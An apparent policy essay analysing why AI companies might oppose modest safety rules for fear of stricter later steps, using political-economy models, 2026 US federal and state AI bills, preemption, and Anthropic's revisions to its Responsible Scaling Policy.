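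The July bill combines all three rungs. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with revenues above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would publish plans and hire auditors. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would also give a licensed verification organization access to their records at any time.

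The bill connects the upper two rungs directly. If a verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary can renew a final order only based on a new finding. The company can ask for a hearing and go to court, but violating an order would cost it up to $10 million per violation per day.

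Other provisions limit how far officials could extend their power. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the size thresholds, which would exempt more companies, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. The clearest sign of a slippery slope in the bill is that the same official would set minimum requirements for safety plans, so the duties of companies already covered could grow without another vote in Congress.

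The verifiers would also become a group with an interest in audits. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes praise from Fathom, which advocates a market of independent verifiers. Verifiers might press for more and stricter audits, or they might try to please the companies that pay them. The bill would require a federal watchdog to report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the AI industry.

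Advocates of regulation match the four signs best. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption. After the sponsors narrowed the preemption, he called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws. Similarly, the consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the draft in June but endorsed the revised bill, according to a release on Capitol Releases.

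These advocates liked the duties on companies but disliked the clause that moved power from the states to Washington. In a June letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states also warned of a later step, in which the technology industry would "weaponize" the freeze in court to strike down state laws. The advocates' opposition fell when the sponsors limited the preemption clause. Their case differs slightly from the basic model because preemption was part of the first step. But most of the harm to them would have come later, when states could no longer pass certain laws.

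An election then changed the bargain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. It also cites a Politico article saying that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Trahan released an outline of the new version on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

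A company that backed the July bill for its limit on state rules would have seen the offer change within four months. The bill had not become law, so nobody broke a binding promise, but the episode shows why a company might give little weight to a limit that depends on the next election. The Democratic majorities are also too small to pass a bill alone, falling at least four votes short of the 60 usually needed in the Senate and well short of the two thirds of both houses needed to override a veto. The July bill will lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

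Senators discussed an even stronger combination. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to preempt state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), and let the federal government block unsafe models. Under this plan, Congress would limit what the states could do next but immediately give federal officials the most restrictive power. That would reassure a company that feared regulation by California or New York, but give a company that feared federal regulation more to worry about than before.

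### Cost and conflicting rules

Many industry objections are about the practical and economic effects of regulation, rather than power or later steps. In May 2026 the trade association CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill because it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. CCIA has also estimated that federal preemption would save the national government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate is mainly a growth forecast based on CCIA's own assumptions.

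At a debate in December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they may collect to do so (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a harmonized national approach. Taken at face value, his remarks express direct-cost opposition.

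Butler's proposal comes close to the strict national law that could test this claim. Congress would adopt the strongest protections that any state has established, and courts would settle direct conflicts between state and federal rules. If companies want one set of rules above all, they should like much of this proposal, though states could still add requirements that didn't conflict. If they reject it and accept a weaker national law, they probably also care about how strict the rules are. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework like the one proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell could help both consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws.

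Some opponents do argue from a slippery slope. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* claims that the worst AI proposals are "contagious" and spread rapidly between states. That is the second sign, but the first is missing because R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, also considers the original proposals harmful. The contagion metaphor also suggests that bills pass more easily than they do. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, about 12 percent, by CCIA's count.

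### Political spending

AI investors have spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 several of them launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates). It had more than $100 million in initial commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. According to Built In, such funds aim to elect candidates who can defeat or reshape AI bills.

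$100 million seems far too much to spend on avoiding the cost of publishing a safety plan. Fear of later laws would lead donors to spend this much, because a campaign against one sponsor also warns legislators elsewhere who might propose the next bill. But the donors wanted to influence AI policy as a whole, including laws that would directly cost them a great deal, so we can't infer their view of modest safeguards from the size of the fund. The industry was also divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

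In Acemoglu's model of landowners, an elite that can buy influence has less to fear from losing formal power. AI companies that can spend money to shape elections may therefore be more willing to tolerate a first safeguard, but the same spending also helps them block it.

### Executives who asked for rules

By September 2026, some of the largest developers were asking for more regulation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, as saying that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and third-party audits. Audits had been too controversial for California and New York a year earlier. Either of two changes could have increased support for them. Preemption was now part of the discussion, which might have reassured companies, and recent incidents, including one at the AI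 company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents, had made inaction more dangerous.

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

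President Trump rejected the idea of guardrails within days. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI needed only a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He preferred to leave control with the person in office. His reply shows none of the four signs clearly. He did not call the executives' proposals tolerable in themselves or warn of what might follow them. Because he could veto any federal law, he was the most powerful opponent of binding safeguards at that point, while two leading developers were asking for them.

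On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. *United States*, Tam's survey of the country's frontier AI rules, counts the accord among the voluntary, industry-led measures the administration has favoured.

This voluntary accord resembles the arrangement Acemoglu and colleagues use to prove that inefficient regimes cannot last when payoffs and power are separable. The companies could gain some of the public trust that audits bring while keeping the right to decide what happens next. But if trust requires a law that companies can't abandon, a voluntary accord will not produce the same benefit, just as the middle class would not invest without real power.

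The executives' requests are strong evidence that AI companies don't oppose every early safeguard. They are weaker evidence that companies don't fear later steps, because a national law can let companies escape stricter state laws, and a large developer may also gain from rules that burden its competitors. Anthropic's support for a state law is harder to explain as an attempt to escape state regulation. Support for strong measures also extends beyond AI developers. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked the new Congress to give the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

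### Is the slope real?

Illinois required audits less than a year after California enacted SB 53, a transparency law without them. This sequence is consistent with the fear that transparency rules lead to stricter ones, as is Newsom's description of SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, reported in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But Volokh's inequality depends on the difference between the chance of audits with the first law and the chance without it, and there are several reasons to think that this difference was small.

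The demand for audits began before SB 53 became law. SB 1047 in 2024, the first version of RAISE and Michigan's HB 4668 all included them. California's law also didn't give anyone in Illinois a vote. Illinois adopted safety plans and audits in the same law, so its audit requirement didn't depend on California's plans. Events between the two laws may have mattered more. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which reportedly could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS notes that this increased concern about frontier AI even in an administration that opposed regulation.

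California's SB 53 may still have made it easier for Illinois legislators to add audits. The law gave other states tested wording, and companies that had already written plans for California could meet the same requirement in Illinois at little extra cost. Drafts and committee records from Illinois could show whether its legislators started from the Californian text and why they added audits.

In New York, by contrast, California's SB 53 seems to have led to a weaker law. In June 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill, the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, which included a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. After Newsom signed SB 53, Hochul's amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to it and removed the ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the signed act as closely following California's. A modest first law may therefore become the model for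 weakening a more ambitious bill. The companies that accepted SB 53 may have gained from it in New York, even though Illinois later went further.

The kill switch, the top rung, disappeared from state bills after 2024, but a power to stop models returned in the federal proposals of 2026. Anyone who predicted in 2024 that pressure for such a power would return was right. But it is hard to attribute its return to the modest laws, because no state that had adopted safety plans introduced it and Congress had adopted no earlier rung.

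Other governments have loosened their AI rules or slowed down in tightening them. Colorado enacted a broad AI law in 2024, but that did not prevent its opponents from weakening it. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. Colorado made the change while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the federal Justice Department were suing over the old law, and before any court had ruled.

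The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set dates for its later steps from the start. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, with another year for AI in products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that legislators have postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The same amendments added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The postponed duties concern how people use AI, so the delay is not a direct test of safety plans for frontier models. But it shows that companies can win a delay even after legislators have written the next step into law.

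## Making the first step a credible stopping place

If a company opposes a modest safeguard because it fears stricter regulation later, legislators can try to rule it out. In the basic model, ruling it out would be enough, because even a very patient elite would accept a constitutional monarchy that was sure to last. But any limit has to hold after the reformers have gained power, when they would benefit from removing it.

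### Supermajorities and vetoes

One solution is to require more than an ordinary majority for further change. If the middle class needed the elite's consent to introduce democracy, the elite could safely accept constitutional monarchy. But people may vote to abolish the rule that protects a minority. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) studies which voting rules would survive such a vote.

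In their model, voters will later choose between the status quo and a change, but for now they know only how likely they are to want the change. A voting rule is the number of votes a change needs to pass. As in Gafni's later model, voters prefer rules that put them on the winning side more often, and a rule is self-stable if no other rule can win enough votes under it to replace it.

One of Barberà and Jackson's examples has ten voters. Six are eager for change, and each has a 99 percent chance of supporting a proposal. The other four are cautious, and each has a 1 percent chance. The eager voters prefer a threshold of four votes. If only three people support a proposal, they are almost certainly all eager voters, but any particular eager voter is slightly more likely to be against it than for it. If four people support it, he is probably one of them. By similar reasoning, the cautious voters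 prefer a threshold of eight.

| Votes needed for a change | Who would like a different threshold | Can they change it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The four cautious voters, who want 8 | Yes |
| 5 or 6 | The six eager voters, who want 4, and the four cautious voters, who want 8 | Yes, the eager voters can |
| 7 | Both groups | No |
| 8 | The six eager voters, who want 4 | No |

Simple majority rule, which requires six votes here, is therefore not self-stable, but thresholds of seven and eight are. If all ten voters were equally likely to want change, they would all be content with majority rule. In some groups with three or more types of voters, no threshold is self-stable.

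Barberà and Jackson's solution is a separate rule for changing the voting rule. They prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions is always self-stable if changing it requires unanimity. At least one voter always opposes raising the threshold above a majority and at least one always opposes lowering it, so no change can get unanimous support. In the example, the cautious voters would block a lower threshold and the eager voters would block a higher one.

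A weaker requirement may also work, but only if the people who want to change the rule are too few to meet it. Requiring seven votes to replace majority rule would protect it if only six voters wanted to replace it. Reformers who offer such a guarantee therefore have to consider how large the group they empower may become.

The guarantee also has to cover the voting threshold itself. California used to require a two-thirds vote to approve school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot initiative. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55 percent. It passed with 53.4 percent of the vote, too little to approve a school bond under either rule.

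The voters in this model consider only the next change. If the six eager voters looked further ahead, they would stop at five, because lowering the threshold to four would let the cautious voters raise it to eight on their own. Slippery-slope opposition can therefore protect part of a voting rule that has no formal protection.

Acemoglu and colleagues' 2020 essay ends by discussing how to design institutions that last, and its framework implies that protecting the wrong institution can backfire. In the four-regime example, the king accepts a council because the investors won't replace it with a parliament, fearing that a parliament would soon lead to votes for all. A clause that made the parliament permanent would remove that fear, and the king would then refuse the council. A guarantee should therefore protect the halfway arrangement, not a later one.

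### When actual power changes

A clause grants only formal power, so it may not hold if a group gains enough money, numbers or force to override it, as happened in the United States and Lebanon.

Under the Missouri Compromise of 1820, Congress agreed to admit Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free state. It also banned slavery in the rest of the Louisiana Purchase north of latitude 36°30′. Admitting the two states left 12 slave states and 12 free states, so senators from the slave states could block laws against slavery even though the free states had a growing majority in the House of Representatives.

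The balance lasted until Congress admitted California as a free state in 1850. In 1854 the Kansas–Nebraska Act repealed the ban on slavery north of the line, and in 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never had the power to impose it. The Civil War began four years later. The line was part of an ordinary law, and the equal number of states was only a practice, so neither had much protection once the two sides stopped wanting to preserve them. Still, the balance in the Senate lasted three decades, and an elite with the basic model's payoffs and a β of 0.9 would need it to last only 8.7 years.

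Lebanon's National Pact of 1943 was an unwritten agreement among leaders of the country's religious communities. It reserved the presidency for a Maronite Christian, the post of prime minister for a Sunni Muslim and, in practice, the post of speaker for a Shia Muslim. Christians received six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, a ratio based on the 1932 census. Lebanon has not held another official census, partly because the results could undermine the division of power.

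Muslims came to outnumber Christians, and many Muslim leaders demanded a larger share of power. A civil war followed from 1975 to 1990. The pact's rigidity was only one cause, along with Palestinian armed groups and foreign intervention. The Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped end the war, gave the two religions equal numbers of parliamentary seats and transferred much of the president's power to the cabinet.

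Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* describes three conditions that the political scientists Barry Weingast and Sonia Mittal consider necessary for a constitution to last:

1. It limits what governments may do, so that people have less to lose when their opponents win.
2. People agree on what the limits are, so that they can act together against a government that exceeds them.
3. It can adapt to shocks such as new technology or changes in population.

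The National Pact had no good procedure for adapting to changes in population. The second condition helps explain how a clause can hold even when no outsider enforces it. Everyone can see when a government breaks a ban on new rules before 2030, so that ban is easier to defend than a ban on "unreasonable" rules.

The first condition suggests that reformers can also reassure opponents by making the next step less harmful to them, even if it remains possible. In the basic model, raising the elite's payoff under democracy from 2 to 5 removes its reason to refuse. A similar guarantee for AI companies might limit fines or give them a quick court hearing before an official can stop a model for long.

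### A ban on further rules for a fixed period

A legislature can also promise not to add rules for a set number of years. This promise may be more believable than a permanent one, because the legislators who make it give up less and may still be in office when it expires.

A more patient opponent needs a longer ban. With the elite's payoffs, a three-year guarantee is enough only if β is below about 0.74, while a ten-year guarantee is enough if β is below about 0.91. A short freeze on state AI laws may therefore satisfy a start-up that needs to raise money next year, but not a large company planning data centres that will operate for decades.

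The ban also has to survive its full term. When β is 0.9, the elite tolerates at most about a 7 percent chance each year that democracy will follow. If a new legislature is more likely than that to repeal the ban and introduce democracy, even a ban with no expiry date won't persuade the elite. In that case, reformers should make repeal harder instead of extending the ban.

A fixed term may also give those who want stricter rules a deadline. They can use the waiting period to draft the rules and build support, and may pass them as soon as the ban expires. By then the first reform is already in place, so the opponent can't return to the original status quo. The delay is still useful because it gives legislators time to learn more about the first reform and the opponent time to prepare for the second.

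### Preemption as a promise

Preemption lets Congress promise that states will not go beyond a national standard. Companies have some reason to believe the promise, because federal law overrides conflicting state law and companies can ask a court to block a state that ignores it.

Giving a single legislature sole authority over AI law may greatly reduce the chance of a further step. Suppose that each of the 50 states has a 2 percent chance of passing a strict AI law in a given year, independently of the others. Then the chance that at least one passes such a law is about 64 percent. A company that sells the same model everywhere may have to follow the strictest state's rules throughout the country, so it has reason to prefer a single legislature that rarely passes anything. But if that legislature passes a strict law, the company can't avoid it by leaving one state.

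The main weakness of preemption is that one Congress can't bind the next. A later Congress could restore the states' authority or introduce stricter federal rules through an ordinary law. Such a law would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, which gives the ceiling some protection. But that threshold comes from the Senate's own rules and practice, and a simple majority removed it for most appointments in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. As with California's school-bond rule, changing the threshold takes fewer votes than meeting it.

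Preemption also does not prevent further federal action, so it reassures only companies that trust Congress and federal officials more than they trust the states.

### Reforms without a new regulator

Reformers can also design the first step so that nobody gains the power to take the next one, as California did when it passed SB 53 without creating an agency that can write further rules. Opponents can then believe that the reform will stop there, because this doesn't depend on a new regulator's restraint. Theorem 3 implies that a reform should be easier to pass if its benefits don't depend on a transfer of power.

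This approach makes the law harder to enforce because, without inspectors, the public has to rely on company reports and on employees or outsiders who notice omissions. In a hypothetical example, reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in lost sales. If inspectors would discover half of all concealed incidents, a fine of just over $10 million would make reporting cheaper than concealment. If, without inspectors, only one concealed incident in 20 would come to light, the fine would have to be more than $100 million. Large fines can partly replace inspectors, but they also increase opposition to the law based on its direct costs.

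The rules may also become outdated. An agency could revise the definition of a serious incident within months, but without an agency, the legislature has to pass another law to change it. Companies may see that requirement as protection, while people worried about AI risks may see it as the main defect.

Published reports can still lead to stricter rules by changing opinion. A company that fears this would want less disclosure as well as a weaker regulator.

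### Duties that start only under stated conditions

A law can also set in advance when stricter duties will begin. For example, it could require only safety plans until a model shows a specified dangerous capability or causes a specified kind of incident, and then require audits.

Making a stricter safeguard conditional on a future capability can produce agreement because people disagree about the risks. Suppose a company would gain 2 from a modest safeguard and lose 20 from a stricter one. If it thinks an unconditional law would raise the chance of the stricter safeguard by 30 percentage points, its expected loss of 6 exceeds its gain of 2, and it opposes the law. If the stricter safeguard would apply only after a capability that the company considers 5 percent likely to appear, its expected loss is only 1, and it supports the law. Safety advocates who think that capability is 60 percent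 likely to appear may support the same law because they expect the stricter safeguard to take effect.

Under such a law, stricter duties start if the condition is met and not otherwise. The company needs to believe that the duties won't start unless the condition is met, but a later legislature could impose them anyway, as easily as it could override any other ceiling. Advocates need to believe that the duties will start once it is met, and companies may lobby to postpone them when they are about to become costly.

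Someone must also decide whether the condition has been met. If the company runs the tests, it has a reason not to search thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. If an outside body runs them, that body gains the power to trigger the next step, and the company may fear it as much as it would fear a regulator. An incident is often easier to recognize than a capability, but waiting for one means the stricter safeguard comes after some harm has been done.

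### Anthropic's revised conditions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy introduced in September 2023, offers evidence about how such conditions work in practice. It set stricter safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels, for more dangerous AI capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

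Anthropic replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy commits the company to delaying development or deployment in only two situations, both involving models that could greatly accelerate research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
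|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own safeguards at least match theirs |

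Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to continue would probably be greatest. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation exists.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that it had trouble telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

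Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to make a strong case, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND, a research organization, concluded in a report that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

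The company could make this change because it had made the promise and was also the decisive group. Under the policy, the chief executive and another senior official propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had even warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. But the insider acknowledges that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself more firmly.

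Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that unilateral commitments make no sense if competitors are "blazing ahead". Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any AI company's safety promises. Both sides have a point. The policy allowed revision, but a promise to pause is useful to outsiders mainly if it holds when the company has strong reasons not to pause.

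Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions from September 2023 to May 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached a ninth, version 3.4, in July. Some changes increased outside control. In April, for example, the Trust gained the power to approve the experts who review the company's risk reports. That month the company clarified that it remains free to pause in situations the policy doesn't cover. The current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but doesn't commit it to pausing.

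The company has also twice revised its definition of the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. In April it specified that the test was faster progress in AI capabilities, not more productive researchers. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. A legislature that made new duties depend on such a threshold would have the same trouble defining it, and would probably take longer to correct mistakes.

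The earlier conditions had an effect. Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025 and says the burden was reasonable. It then replaced its commitments for the higher levels before they applied, partly because a single company might be unable to meet them. This is consistent with the commitment problem, since the company kept its promise while doing so was manageable and changed it when keeping it looked likely to be very burdensome.

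A law would avoid part of this problem, because companies couldn't rewrite it on their own. It would also bind competitors, which would weaken Anthropic's main reason for the revision. But deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold would be just as hard.

The policy also shows that a company may want a voluntary step to lead to a compulsory one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic counts such laws as a success and has set a goal of proposing a "regulatory ladder", a set of policies that become stricter as risks increase.

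### Is a ceiling worth accepting?

A ceiling firm enough to reassure opponents also prevents stronger safeguards if AI turns out to be more dangerous than expected. People who want such safeguards have to decide whether a modest law now is worth this risk.

Suppose a modest safeguard would prevent 3 units of harm but can pass only with a ceiling. There is a 30 percent chance that the risks prove severe, in which case a stronger safeguard would prevent 20 units. If the legislature, without the ceiling, would pass the stronger safeguard in only one severe case out of five, the ceiling's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × 20, or 1.2, and the bargain is worth accepting. If it would do so in three out of five, the expected loss is 3.6, which is more than the modest safeguard would prevent. Advocates should therefore be more willing to accept a ceiling if they have little chance of getting stronger rules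 without one.

Advocates have other reasons to accept. Safety plans and incident reports give legislators information they can use when the ceiling expires. Congress might also remove the ceiling early after a serious accident. That possibility makes the ceiling less of a concession for advocates, but companies may still value it if they expect strict rules after an accident anyway and care mainly about avoiding them in quieter years.

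The strongest objection is that AI changes quickly. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, its models were little more than chat programs. By February 2026 they could browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long tasks on their own. A three-year freeze adopted with that first policy would still have been in force. Removing a ceiling after an accident would also be too late if the harm was irreversible, and companies that had planned around the ceiling would have a reason to defend it.

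A conditional ceiling might reduce the conflict. Congress could bar new state duties for a few years but have the ban end automatically if a specified kind of incident occurred or an independent body found that a model had a specified capability. Companies that considered these events unlikely would lose little, and advocates would keep the right to act when it mattered most. But both sides would have to be able to recognize the condition and trust the tester, and Anthropic's experience suggests that even a single company struggles to define a clear threshold for its own models.

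If no such condition is available, a short ceiling that limits only the states is easier to justify than a long one that also restricts federal action. The short one gives companies less certainty, so the most patient companies may still refuse. But a ceiling that can't adapt may not give them much more certainty, because people who urgently need a change may override it, as they did in Lebanon.

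## Which reform to put first, and when to adopt several at once

Reformers who cannot convince others that reform will stop at a certain point can still choose what to propose first. They can take small steps, combine several reforms into one decision, or start with measures that win supporters and leave the burdensome ones for later. An opponent who looks ahead will ask who decides the next step under each plan, and whether he will still be able to stop it.

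### Small steps that voters can reverse

When communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, governments had to free prices, sell state firms and set up banks and courts, without knowing how well any of it would work. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) model a government that chooses the speed and order of such reforms. They find that a gradual programme may be easier to start than a "big bang" that introduces everything at once. People can judge the first reform before accepting the rest, and turning back early does less harm.

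In an invented example, a country is considering two reforms. Freeing food prices has an even chance of leading farmers to grow more, which would bring a typical voter 5 a year. If they don't grow more, she gains nothing. Closing loss-making state factories would cost her 3 a year, and undoing either reform would cost her 10 once. The reforms are complementary, meaning each needs the other to work properly. Because the factories drain the treasury, a country that frees prices first must, after a year, either close the factories too or bring back price controls.

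Suppose β is 0.9 and the government proposes both reforms at once. The voter expects to lose 0.5 in the first year. After that she will either keep a package worth 20 or undo it at a loss of 20. These two possibilities cancel out, leaving only the expected first-year loss, so she votes no.

If the government frees prices first, she expects to gain 2.5 in the first year. If farmers respond, she will accept the closures to keep her gains, and the package is again worth 20. If they don't, she pays only 10, because there is only one reform to undo. The plan is worth

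2.5 + 0.9 × (½ × 20 − ½ × 10) = 7,

so she votes yes. If the closures come first, she loses 3 in the first year, learns nothing about farmers, and then has to decide on free prices with no more information than before. That plan is worth −3.45.

Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, also concludes from his models with Dewatripont that governments should start with the reforms most likely to turn out well for voters. Because the reforms are complementary, voters cannot keep only the part they like, and they will accept a less popular reform to protect what they have gained. Starting with a painful reform risks a backlash that reverses the whole program.

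Changing the example shows when bundling is better.

| Situation | Prices first | Both at once | Closures first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 7 | −0.5 | −3.45 |
| Free prices cost the voter 4 in the year before the factories close | 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.45 |
| The same, but farmers are 80 percent likely to respond | 8.6 | 11.8 | 7.62 |

In the last row the package will probably succeed, so the voter has little use for an easy way to reverse it and no reason to endure a bad year. Grigoriadis adds in *Transition*, a set of lecture slides on these models, that small steps have an advantage only if the first reform teaches people something about the package's total effect. If they already know the total effect and are unsure only who will gain, small steps are never better than bundling and may be worse.

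Small steps may also become harder to reverse over time. Dewatripont and Roland find that gradual reform may encourage firms to invest sooner, and in the working-paper version they argue that this investment can protect the reforms from reversal. Reformers may welcome that, but an opponent who accepted the first step because he could undo it should expect that to become harder.

Eastern Europe's experience doesn't show which strategy is better, partly because few countries followed either one consistently. Poland, the standard example of a big bang, freed prices in January 1990, but according to Grigoriadis it delayed mass privatization for years and reformed its taxes and banks only in 1993. China reformed gradually and grew quickly, but its leaders didn't need to win elections, so we can't learn much from its success about how voters respond to small steps.

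Roland also reports the opposing view, that a partial reform creates groups who profit from the halfway arrangement and will block further reform. He points out that people who hold this view often also insist that reforms are complementary. The two claims conflict, because a halfway arrangement that works badly without the next reform should not last.

### When splitting a reform reassures nobody

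The voter in this example takes part in both decisions, whereas the elite in the basic model loses control after the first. An easy way to reverse the first reform does not help the elite, because the middle class will decide whether to use it.

At a β of 0.9, the elite values absolute monarchy at 50, constitutional monarchy followed by democracy at 25, and an immediate move to democracy at 20. Splitting the reform gives the elite one better year, which is far too little to change its mind. If each change of regime also costs a year's income, as in Acemoglu's slides, the elite does worse with two changes (16.2) than with one (18).

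Bundling also lets the middle class buy the elite's consent while the elite can still refuse. The elite would need slightly more than 30 to accept immediate democracy, which is worth 50 more to the middle class than absolute monarchy. If the middle class can raise the money at once, any payment between 30 and 50 leaves both groups better off. A promise to pay once democracy arrives would fail because of the commitment problem. The middle class could instead pay when it proposes constitutional monarchy, but the payment would also have to cover the elite's later loss from democracy, so the two groups would in effect be negotiating over both steps.

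Bundling is a mistake if the later step is unlikely. When democracy had a 5 percent chance of following each year, constitutional monarchy was worth 54.5 to the elite, who accepted it. A package that made democracy certain would have led them to refuse. Reformers should therefore bundle when opponents already regard the next step as nearly inevitable and the package can include something valuable to them and hard to take back. The federal AI bill of July 2026 met only part of this test, because a later Congress could have removed its limit on state rules.

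### Who makes the proposals

Opponents who foresee the whole sequence of reforms and keep their votes may still lose if someone else decides what comes to a vote. In *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy in the Transition*, Dewatripont and Roland (1991) found that a government that controls the reform agenda can win majority approval for plans that hurt the majority over time. It does so by threatening to form a different majority later.

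Suppose a government asks two of three equal groups of workers to give up 2 each. If they refuse, it will take 5 from one of those two next year and give the other two groups a small bonus for their votes. Each of the two groups asked faces an even chance of losing 5, so both accept the loss of 2.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues prove a much more general result in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), published in the *American Economic Review* as *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (2023). In their model, one person makes a proposal in each of several rounds. Voters choose between the proposal and the current policy, and the winner becomes the current policy for the next round. Only the policy that remains after the last round takes effect. The proposer cannot commit to future proposals, and everyone foresees how the game will go.

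Their example has four policies. It starts at *z*, the one that the proposer likes least.

| | Favourite | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Voter 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Voter 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

In the last round, the proposer offers the policy she likes best among those that two voters prefer to the current one. This takes the group from *z* to *y*, from *y* to *x*, or from *x* to *w*. With three rounds, she can move the group from *z* to *w*. She proposes *y* first. If it passes, she will propose *x* and then *w*. If it fails, she has two rounds left, enough to move from *z* to *y* to *x*. The voters are therefore choosing between ending at *w* and ending at *x*, and voters 1 and 3 prefer *w*. They face the same choice in the next two rounds and vote the same way.

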